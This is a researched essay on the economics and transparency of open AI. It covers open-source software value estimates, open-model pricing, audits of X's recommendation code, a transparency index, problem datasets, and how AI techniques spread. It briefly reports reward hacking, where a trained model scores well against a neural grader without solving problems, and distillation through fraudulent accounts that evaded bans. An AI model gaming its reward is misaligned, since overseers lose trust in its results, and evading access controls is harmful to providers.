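Public release gives people less control over their data than this kind of sharing does. A patient who sells a scan to three companies knows who has it and can turn down a fourth. Someone whose record appears in a public dataset can do neither, and cannot withdraw it once others have copied it. Data's non-rival nature supports wide use, but licensing it to many firms could capture much of the benefit without publication. Licensing would not make the data more transparent, however. In the housing-benefit example, the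 office could sell its 80,000 claim records to a dozen software companies, and the charity still couldn't see that investigators had checked translated forms more often.

### What open-source software is worth

Free goods have no price, which makes their value hard to measure. *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, contains the best-known estimate. According to The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*, the researchers combined a survey of the open-source code inside companies' products with a dataset of the code that runs on companies' websites. They then estimated the cost of replacing that code.

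Rewriting all the widely used open-source packages once would cost 4.15 billion dollars. If every company that uses them had to write its own version, the total cost would be 8.8 trillion dollars, more than 2,000 times as much and more than the 3.4 trillion that the world spent on software in 2020. A summary of the study in *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) gives a range of 2.6 to 13.2 trillion for the larger figure. According to the same summary, about 3,000 programmers wrote the code that accounts for 96 per cent of this value.

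The gap between 4 billion and 8.8 trillion dollars illustrates non-rivalry, since the smaller figure is the cost of writing the software once and the larger is the cost of writing it again for every user. However, the larger figure is doubtful as a measure of value. For the program with a hundred users, the same method would multiply the 2,000-dollar development cost by 100 and arrive at 200,000 dollars, although the program is worth only 5,050 dollars to them in total. Nobody would pay 2,000 dollars to replace something worth at most 100 dollars to them. Companies that lost their open-source software would buy a commercial substitute, share the cost of a replacement with others or do without. The smaller figure is too low, because it measures what the software cost to write rather than what people gain from it.

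Soon after publication, the programmer Chad Whitacre called the paper "fundamentally flawed", though helpful in parts, and noted that the Linux Foundation had sponsored it (*Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, 2024). The Foundation supports open-source projects and has an interest in a high estimate, though that does not make the calculations wrong. The $8.8 trillion figure is best read as the cost of a hypothetical world in which nobody shares code.

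### Unused savings from open models

Nagle and Yue used a different method for AI models, drawing on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from applications to whichever model the customer chooses. They estimate that it handles just under 1 per cent of the market. Between May and September 2025, open models (which they define to include those with only open weights) processed about 20 per cent of the tokens but received about 4 per cent of the revenue. The average price per million tokens, weighted by use, was $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, open models scored about 90 per cent as high as closed ones.

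Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that had an open rival with a higher test score and a lower price. Qwen 235B, for instance, scored 75 per cent on GPQA and cost 18 cents per million tokens, while GPT-4.1 scored 67 per cent and cost 2 dollars, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. For each case, they calculated what customers would have saved by switching. The savings came to between 57 and 80 per cent of all spending on the platform, depending on the test and on how they picked the replacement. Applying the middle figure, about 71 per cent, to an estimated world market of 35.1 billion dollars gave 24.8 billion in missed savings for 2025. Other estimates of the market's size gave figures as high as 48.3 billion.

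The calculation assumes that customers care only about price and test scores, and Nagle and Yue acknowledge that this leaves out a lot. A company may have spent months adapting its software to one model. It may want a supplier it can sue, or worry about sending data to an unfamiliar host. Tests may also miss qualities that matter in daily use, such as how often a model invents facts. If these reasons are sound, customers who stay with closed models are getting something for the extra money, and the estimated savings are partly illusory. But customers may simply not have noticed the cheaper models, or may wrongly believe that an open model will expose their data, in which case they could save money by switching, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

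Extending the results from OpenRouter, one small platform, to the whole market adds further uncertainty. Its customers have chosen a service that makes switching between models easy, so they may use open models more than other people do. The data also leaves out chatbot subscriptions and models that companies run on their own machines. Some of the savings do not require open models, because many customers could have moved to a newer, cheaper closed one.

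In terms of the earlier example, most of the 24.8 billion dollars resembles the 2,550 dollars that buyers pay the developer rather than the 1,225 dollars of lost value, because the calculation only moves existing use to cheaper models. It leaves out the people whom high prices keep from using AI at all, who are the source of the static loss. If customers did switch, much of their savings would come out of closed developers' revenue, some of which now pays for research. Nagle and Yue also calculated that open models were already saving their users a much smaller sum in 2025, between 350 million and 1.23 billion dollars across the market. None of their figures includes the value of learning from open models or building new ones on them, which they think might be larger than the savings they measured.

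### Open models' share of use and revenue in 2026

When Mozilla launched its first report on open-source AI in July 2026, it combined figures from different periods. It announced that open models handled roughly a third of real-world AI use but captured only 4 per cent of the revenue, a gap that Krikorian, its chief technology officer, described as the prize in the political fight over open models. According to Shrivastava (2026), in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, the third is a share of tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025, while the 4 per cent covers May to September of that year, when open models' share of use was only a fifth. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), which draws on the same report, gives the matching figures of 20 per cent and 4 per cent.

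In Nagle and Yue's data, open models cost about 16 per cent as much as closed ones. At that ratio, a fifth of the tokens would bring in about 4 per cent of the revenue, which matches the actual figure, and a third would bring in about 7 per cent. Open models' share of revenue is still far below their share of use, but the gap is smaller than Mozilla's headline suggests. Both numbers describe one platform, not what Krikorian called "the world's AI work".

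Open models have gained ground since. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August, measured by tokens, had open weights, and that Chinese companies built seven of those eight. Token counts overstate how many people use a model, because a coding agent can use a great many tokens on one task. Closed models still led by number of requests in June, but on 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google, which had been first for 51 weeks. The edition's main usage figures don't include a new revenue share, so the 2025 figure is still the best available.

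Prices have begun to rise. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first such increase that Mozilla had recorded for an open model. If a model's weights are public, other hosts can undercut an increase like this, but only if they have spare chips. Competition can lower an open model's price only to the cost of running it.

Mozilla's survey of developers points to the same limit. Of those who adopted open models, 51 per cent had put them into production, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. For closed models, the share rose from 54 per cent at the smallest companies to 73 per cent at those with more than 1,000 employees. For open models, it rose only from 53 to 57 per cent. Mozilla blames a shortage of tools and support. The developer of a closed model sells it together with servers, maintenance and technical help, while a company that downloads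 weights has to arrange those services itself. They are rival goods, so someone has to pay for them even when the weights are free.

The low revenue also affects who will train open models in future. The Open Source Initiative observes that users benefit from low prices, but the people who maintain widely used models may lack the resources to continue. Competition among hosting companies pushes the price down to the cost of computing, which leaves nothing for whoever trained the model, just as the competitive price of Romer's hard disk left nothing for its designers.

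### Copying and understanding

An open release spreads techniques because it is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, but it may not help anyone understand the model. Learning how a model works takes hours of reading, searching and testing, often on expensive processors, and both the hours and the processors are rival. Counts of tokens and downloads measure how much a model is used, so they are not evidence of transparency.

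However, what a reader learns from a release is also non-rival. When the charity's volunteer discovered that claims above 65 points went to an investigator, she could tell every claimant in the city at no extra cost. One careful reader may therefore be enough to justify a release that nobody else studies, so counting readers can understate the case for publication.

Arrow's argument also applies to auditing free software. Suppose an audit of a free program would cost 2,000 dollars and be worth 30 dollars to each of its 100 users. Together they would gain 3,000 dollars, so the audit is worth doing, but no single user would pay 2,000 dollars for a benefit of 30, and each can hope that someone else will. The companies that relied on OpenSSL were in a similar position before Heartbleed, and technology firms afterwards set up a fund to share the cost.

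## What outsiders have learned from released algorithms and data

X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its recommendation algorithm than any other major social network, so it is a good test of how much outsiders can learn from a release. When X published the first code in March 2023, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone interested could "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". In November 2026, two researchers at the University of St. Gallen published a systematic audit of a later version (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026).

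### X's releases since 2023

X has released its code in two public repositories. It opened the first in March 2023 and updated it substantially in July 2023 and September 2025. The second, opened in January 2026, contains a rewritten system. Because of these changes, a finding about one version may not be true of the next.

| Release | What X published | What outsiders still lacked |
|---|---|---|
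| March 2023 | Much of the code that finds and ranks posts, and code for training the ranking model | The trained models, user data and most of the code for detecting rule-breaking posts |
| September 2025 | A rebuilt feed in the same repository, with labels supplied by X's language model, Grok | The ranking models, Grok's prompts and the settings in use |
| January 2026 | A new repository, with a ranking model adapted from Grok | The trained model, its data, the engagement weights and the advertising code |
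| August 2026 | The engagement weights and the rules for hiding posts, added to the new repository | A way to confirm that the live feed runs this code |

Twitter's 2023 announcement, quoted in *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), said the company had withheld training data and model weights partly to protect users' privacy. Without them, outsiders could not run the ranking model to find out why it had shown a given post to a given person. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called this an inherent limitation of code transparency on any social network. He explained that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave more alike than two models trained on different data with the same algorithm.

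### The engagement weights of 2023

Narayanan thought the most important disclosure was a formula that no major platform had published before. A model predicts the probability that a viewer will like a post, reply to it, and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

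X's staff choose these engagement weights, unlike the weights a model learns in training. Twitter published them in a documentation file alongside its machine-learning code. They were not in the main code because Twitter changed them often and stored them separately.

Accounts of that file conflict on how much a reply is worth. Solomon Messing of New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics reported in the center's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that drew a response from the post's author was worth 75. Bekavac and Mayer, citing Messing, put a reply at 27 likes. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, which makes a reply worth 27 likes or 13.5 retweets.

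Twitter probably changed the file. Landian News says the company replaced the original weights, and Narayanan noticed an update soon after the release. If a reply first had a weight of 27 and a retweet a weight of 1, each account is right about a different version. Or someone may have confused likes with retweets. The itemised list is the safer guide to the revised formula because it gives each weight separately.

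### An audit of the 2025 version

Bekavac and Mayer examined the September 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines of code spread over dozens of services. Such audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 studies of online platforms' algorithms in which only one study, of news apps, had inspected source code directly.

The release contains too much code to read from beginning to end, so the researchers worked backwards from the user's feed. They used X's public statements to choose features to examine, such as paid verification and Grok's labels. They then traced each feature from the code that assembles the feed back towards the source of its information, until they found that source in the release or reached something X had withheld. They set aside code that the current feed never calls. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace references between files, and checked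 every claim about the code themselves.

They sorted the components into four levels of inspectability:

- **Fully inspectable:** the logic and its numbers are both public, as with the formula that converts an account's reputation to a score from 0 to 100.
- **Parameter-dependent:** the logic is public, but X sets the numbers elsewhere, so a reader can't tell how strongly the rule acts.
- **Interface only:** the code calls a model or service that X has not released. A reader can see what comes back but not how the service produced it.
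- **Opaque:** the code contains only a name, such as that of an internal table of "evergreen" posts.

As an illustration, they followed a reply by a paying user on its way to the feed of someone who doesn't follow that user.

| Stage | What a reader can see | What is missing | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding posts | About 35 sources offer posts by accounts the viewer doesn't follow | Which sources run, and how many posts each supplies | Parameter-dependent or interface only |
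| First filters | The reply must be less than 48 hours old, not a duplicate and not already seen | Nothing | Fully inspectable |
| Adding information | The system looks up the author's paid badge and, if switched on, Grok's labels | The services that supply them | Interface only |
| Ranking | A model predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the system adds them up using weights | The model and the weights | Interface only and parameter-dependent |
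| Later filters | If switched on, four filters remove posts that Grok considers gory, adult, violent or spam | How Grok decides | Parameter-dependent, relying on interface-only labels |
| Assembly | Advertisements and suggestions go into fixed positions | The code behind a row of videos | Fully inspectable, except for the opaque video product |

At the ranking stage, X's released code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply. A reply from someone the viewer doesn't follow therefore keeps about 56 per cent of its score. These are defaults, however, and X can override them on the live system.

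The audit found 13 dead ends, places where code that appears to run depends on something missing from the release. Two are the ranking models. Another is the set of 30 engagement weights, which all default to zero in the public code, so a reader can list the kinds of engagement the system predicts but cannot tell which ones X rewards. Three concern Grok's labels, and the rest include the selection of evergreen posts and the switches that decide which features run.

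The release also contains three 2023 pipelines that X left in the repository when it rebuilt the feed. Their files refer to 36 parameters that the July 2023 version defined but the 2025 version does not. The old code includes filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and a rule that helped verified authors reach strangers. An auditor who had not checked whether the current feed uses this code could have accused X of practices it had dropped, or counted the 36 parameters as further gaps in the release.

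### What the release did reveal

The clearest findings concern the paid checkmark on X, then called Twitter. The March 2023 code multiplied a subscriber's score by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for those who did not. Narayanan pointed out that a score's effect on reach depends on how users respond, so these multipliers did not mean two to four times as many readers. Twitter had advertised priority for subscribers' replies but not the boost for their ordinary posts. The code therefore revealed a paid advantage that users did not know about, though the company could have simply announced it.

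By 2025 the explicit boost for verified authors was gone, but the ranking model still received the author's verification status as an input. That status may raise a post's score, lower it or have no effect. To find out, an auditor would need access to the model to score the same post with the status switched on and off.

More surprisingly, the code includes a Grok label that marks a post's political inclination, such as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label only tracks statistics and does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But if X turns on a logging switch, the system records how many posts of each political label it has shown to each identified viewer. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether the switch is on or whether another part of the company uses the counts.

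The published list of fields showed that X had built the means to infer the politics of posts and count them for each reader, and it gave regulators a specific question to ask. Outsiders could hardly have found this political label by watching the feed, since a label that doesn't affect ranking doesn't change what appears there.

### What the language model hid

Grok made other decisions harder to inspect. In 2023 Twitter published the training code for one of its abuse classifiers, including the eight categories of violation, but not the data or trained weights. In the 2025 code, Grok can label a post as spam, "slop" or low quality, but nothing in the release defines those terms. The filters that act on the labels are easy to read, but they don't show a user whose post disappears why it was labeled.

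Publishing Grok's prompts and weights would only partly help auditors, according to Bekavac and Mayer. A language model may give a different answer when run again on the same post. X stores one set of labels for each post, so auditors would also need those labels to find out what happened in a particular case.

The auditors suggest four other improvements: descriptions of Grok's prompts and error rates, the settings in use, a list of the code that actually runs, and updates that keep pace with the live system. The lack of timely updates is a large gap. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm changed every 24 to 48 hours, but the first repository has had only two substantial updates since it opened. The audit therefore describes the released code and cannot establish what X's servers were doing. Outsiders also cannot tell from the release which omissions are justified by security or trade secrets.

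### The new repository of 2026

The system that X published on 20 January 2026 went further in replacing handmade rules. According to its documentation, X removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" (quoted in PPC Land, 2026). The Grok-based model learns which posts to rank highly from each user's history of likes, replies and other actions. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse this version.

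In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun of Cornell University called the code "redacted" and said it gave a pretence of transparency because nobody could really use it for an audit. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, since biased data could produce a biased model regardless of the code. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social networks, said researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs.

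Narayanan's account shows that the 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities from a trained model. Lazzaroni therefore overstated the change by saying that the earlier version had simply counted likes and shares, while the new one relied on Grok's predictions. X did remove many of the visible rules around the model. Citing security, it withheld the engagement weights it had published in 2023. It also left out the code for choosing advertisements, which Musk had promised ten days earlier.

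X has since answered some of these complaints. *What changed*, an anonymous guide to the code, reports that an update in May added a version of the ranking system that people can run, but warns that the live models may differ. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that on 13 August X added its working engagement weights and the code that filters posts. Many descriptions of the January release still say that X keeps its weights secret, which is no longer true.

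*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that analyses the August code with the help of AI, gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a link and minus 234 for a report. The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people have done, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. The large weight on reports mainly compensates for how rarely people report anything. If the model gives a viewer a 10 per cent chance of liking a post, a 1 per cent chance of replying and a 0.02 per cent chance of reporting it, the like and the reply each add 0.05 to the score, and the report subtracts about 0.047.

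Readers of the August release can therefore learn what X wants its feed to encourage, one of the main questions left open after the 2025 audit. They still have to trust that the live system uses these numbers. In July Musk promised to open X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to confirm that it matches the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). That check would improve transparency more than another code release would.

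### What researchers learned without the code

The best evidence about how X's feed affects people comes from studies of its users. Twitter's own researchers found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the left in six of seven countries (cited in Bekavac and Mayer). In a 2026 experiment with nearly 5,000 users, turning on the algorithmic feed appeared to shift their opinions in a conservative direction, and the effect persisted after they returned to a chronological feed (Nature Asia, 2026).

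Another 2026 study found that the feed puts engagement above all else and shows more infuriating posts to people who call themselves Democrats. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the reason for the difference between the parties is unclear. Code could help identify the cause, which might be the choice of candidate posts, the engagement weights or the users' own habits. Each would call for a different remedy. Reading code and studying users complement each other, but only studies of users can establish that there is an effect to explain.

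### Scoring companies on what they disclose

X's releases concern one system. The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares companies that build large general-purpose models, mostly language models, on how much they disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published it since 2023.

The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its tested abilities and risks; and 36 concern its use and effects after release. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the research team compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two team members scored every item separately and agreed 89 per cent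 of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025 (the paper's summary gives it as 40). The team also changed the test, so the drop doesn't by itself show that transparency collapsed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, only 9 were unchanged, and many of the revised ones were stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in earlier editions for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for.

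The choice of companies also changed. Four newcomers scored between 14 and 32, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and its score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Of the companies the team approached, 30 per cent agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before.

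### Open weights and low scores

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five companies whose flagship models had open weights scored 50 on average, and the eight others about 35. The open group led in all three parts of the index, but two companies account for the whole lead.

| Company with open weights | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
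| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |

IBM's score is the highest in the history of the index. It was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and to give outside parties such as auditors access to the data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose downloadable models are far more influential than IBM's, averaged 30. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which kept their flagship models closed, averaged about 40. So a developer can let anyone download its model and still disclose less about it than a competitor with a closed model.

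A company's type of customer may affect its score more than whether it releases weights. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer all scored well, though Writer is a closed developer. All three sell mainly to businesses, which may demand information before they sign a contract. The index covers only 13 companies, too few to separate customer type from other explanations. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored higher, so the scores partly reflect how much effort each company was willing to make.

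The index excludes non-profits such as Ai2, which releases all the data for its Olmo models, so it understates how much an open developer can disclose. It also measures something narrower than transparency. A company can get a point for publishing a figure that nobody can check, while DeepSeek gets only one point for releasing a model's weights, which allow thousands of experiments. The scores are best read as a record of what companies are willing to tell the public, and whether a company releases its weights has been a poor predictor of its score.

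### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Outsiders have got firmer answers from released datasets than from X's code, because they wanted to know what the datasets contained and could search them to find out. In 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

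In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's list included links to images of child sexual abuse. He could not lawfully collect and view such images, so he relied on the score LAION had given each entry for how likely it was to be unsafe. He submitted the links of high-scoring entries to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He then searched for entries that resembled the matches and had child-protection specialists check the results. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations had confirmed about 1,000.

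That is roughly one entry in 1.8 million. Someone who inspected 10,000 random entries would have had about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding one. A summary of the data, or a small sample for auditors, would almost certainly have missed the problem.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and Thiel's team. The new version did not fix copies of the original that others had already downloaded, or models already trained on it. The original release had also done harm because anyone who downloaded all the linked images would have unknowingly acquired illegal material.

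### Pirated books in The Pile

At the end of 2020, EleutherAI, the group behind the Pythia models, released the Pile, a collection of text in 22 parts. One part, Books3, held the text of nearly 200,000 books. EleutherAI disclosed in its paper that the text came from Bibliotik, a site for sharing pirated books, but few book authors read papers about training data.

In 2023 the writer and programmer Alex Reisner extracted ISBNs from the Books3 files and matched them to more than 170,000 titles. The Atlantic published his findings in August and a searchable database in September, which let authors look up their own books. Meta's paper on its first Llama model had named Books3 as a source, so they could also connect their books to a particular company's product. Authors who sued Meta that summer relied on the paper's disclosure.

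In 2023, a Danish anti-piracy group, the Rights Alliance, persuaded the site hosting Books3, part of The Pile, to remove it. EleutherAI and its partners released a replacement for The Pile in 2025, the Common Pile, made up of openly licensed and public-domain text. These changes could not affect existing copies of the data or models already trained on it. The removal also made the original Pythia experiments harder to repeat lawfully, since those models were trained on The Pile.

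Companies may have learned from the case to disclose less about their training data. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Disclosure can help plaintiffs, so it tends to penalise more candid companies. This may help to explain why training data remains one of the weakest areas of the Transparency Index.

### Whether outsiders could have checked closed data

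Outsiders could not have searched a closed dataset as Thiel and Reisner did. They can prompt a closed model to continue a passage from a book, and a long exact continuation suggests that the model was trained on that text. Failure to produce one proves little, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it. For image generators, the equivalent test would mean trying to produce illegal images.

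Courts can force a company to reveal what data it holds. Writers who sued Anthropic learned through the case that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and the company settled for $1.5 billion, a figure Wan and colleagues also cite. The writers were able to check the data despite its secrecy, but they needed lawyers and enough grounds to bring a case, whereas Reisner needed only the files and some programming skill.

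Neither discovery strictly required full publication. A company could use PhotoDNA to check its private images for child sexual abuse material, or let a child-protection organisation do so. This would be better than publishing links to such material, if someone outside the company could confirm that the check had covered the whole dataset. A developer could also let authors search for their books on a web page without releasing the text. But in both cases the company would decide which checks to allow, whereas Thiel and Reisner chose their own.

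## How far and how fast released techniques spread

Meta used the Pile, a text collection, to help train its first Llama model, and Alex Reisner later found pirated books in the same collection. Bostrom expected gains like Meta's to be small in the short term. Whether he was right depends on how techniques reach people who lack them, and on how many of those people would have got them without a release.

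### How techniques travel

A developer can release a technique as a paper, code, a framework, a dataset or model weights. A paper gives a laboratory the method without the finished model, and weights do the reverse. A framework saves engineers time on every model they build with it.

Techniques also spread without a release. Engineers take what they know to their next employer, and competitors can use distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Sometimes the news that something works is enough. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) likens this to the four-minute mile: once one company makes a breakthrough, others put effort into repeating it because they know it can be done. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model of protein structure, from limited public information within seven months of its release.

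These channels all operate at once, so any estimate of a release's effect includes a guess about what would have happened without it. For example, a rival that adopts a released method in March but would have worked it out alone by September has gained only six months.

### The replications of GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, traces how GPT-3 and eight similar models were developed. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months after publication. Meta offered its weights to approved researchers in May 2022.

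| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The estimates are rough, and Cottier's 90 per cent range for GPT-3's total cost is 15 to 130 million dollars. He attributes part of the fall in cost to better chips and part to insights and software that others had published. Meta's chips could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. If they were six times as efficient in practice, everything else explains only a small part of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final training run.

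Computing was also the main obstacle for other groups, followed by a shortage of engineers who had trained models of this size. On Cottier's central estimates, a typical project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, and 31 times as much as it would have cost to collect GPT-3's raw training text. He was 85 per cent confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, no academic group, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had built a publicly known equivalent on its own. EleutherAI tried, using free computing from a cloud company, but its largest model had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

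Of the three things that most helped other developers build models similar to GPT-3, Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first, ahead of donated computing and open-source training tools. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and processors. In his view, they didn't know how useful such a model would be or how predictably larger models improve. He adds that excitement about GPT-3 surged when people began showing what they could do with OpenAI's paid service, rather than when the paper appeared. OpenAI therefore spread this knowledge partly by selling access to a closed model.

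Cottier estimated that, without the relevant papers, another developer would have taken about six months to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months. So publication probably brought the technique forward by months rather than years for the richest laboratories, but the range is too wide to settle whether Bostrom's "small" was right.

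Published tools, datasets, smaller models and details of method can together help others build a model that its developer has kept private. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade". OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3, but researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia published a training framework, Megatron-LM, that served much of the same purpose. Both OPT-175B and BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, used its code. To slow such cascades, Cottier advised developers to stop open-sourcing large new datasets.

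Releasing the weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM increased the number of people who could use such a model much more than the number who could build one. Developers had produced nine comparable models before OPT-175B but had not made the weights of any of them widely accessible. Cottier estimated that by late 2022, hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run one. Producing 150 million words with BLOOM would take a day and cost about $240 in computing, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's service.

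### The recipe for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, but the company kept the method private. It also hid the chain of thought from paying customers. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company's reasons for hiding it, which included "competitive advantage" and a wish to monitor the model's unedited reasoning.

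DeepSeek released R1 four months later, in January 2025, and published both the weights and the method. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the training started from DeepSeek-V3, an existing language model, and used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to the same problem, and a program checks each one against the known solution. The algorithm then rates each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

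advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how much the model can change at once. The model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, because every answer gets the same reward.

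This method works without human-written examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek's experimental version, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 answers per problem, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, so for R1 DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training.

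The paper also describes approaches that caused trouble. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to score answers to reasoning problems, because the model being trained tends to find ways to score well without solving the problem. Such warnings are valuable to competitors because they can prevent failed experiments, and AI companies use most of their computing on experiments, according to Epoch AI.

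DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reasoning training at about $294,000, on top of roughly $5.6 million for the final training run of its base model. Others soon repeated parts of the work for much less. Within days of R1's release, the TinyZero project at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle for under $30. In February 2025 another Berkeley project, DeepScaleR, spent about $4,500 on further training for a small model that DeepSeek had released alongside R1. This raised the model's score on the AIME maths exam from 28.9 to 43.1 per cent, slightly above o1-preview's. Both projects were cheap because they started from models that others had paid to train, and neither produced a general rival to R1.

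*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the training process for DeepSeek's R1 as the de facto reference for this type of reasoning training. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), observed that some Chinese laboratories began building large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many companies needed just six months to come close to the best open models. Part of what they gained may have been confidence and investment rather than technique.

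OpenAI had revealed more about GPT-3 than about o1, but o1's abilities spread faster. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a comparison on the WeirdML benchmark, describes DeepSeek's R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model and notes that open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. By 2024 more companies could train large models, and adding reasoning to a model they already had was fairly cheap. DeepSeek had also done some of the groundwork already, having published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. Two cases can't separate these causes, but they suggest that keeping a method secret may delay rivals only briefly when it is cheap to test.

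### Learning from another model's answers

DeepSeek also used distillation to spread R1's abilities to smaller models. It collected R1's answers and trained several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on them. Epoch AI compares their scores with those of R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token:

| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (a broader mathematics test) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
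|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scores 95 per cent as high as R1 on MATH but only about 70 per cent as high on the other two tests. A developer could therefore choose a benchmark that makes distillation appear to lose almost no performance. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, across a wide range of abilities, distillation lets a company match a stronger model with several times less computing.

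Distillation also works on closed models, because a company that sells access has to let customers see the model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it alleged that the developers used resellers who spread requests over many accounts and replaced each one it banned. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

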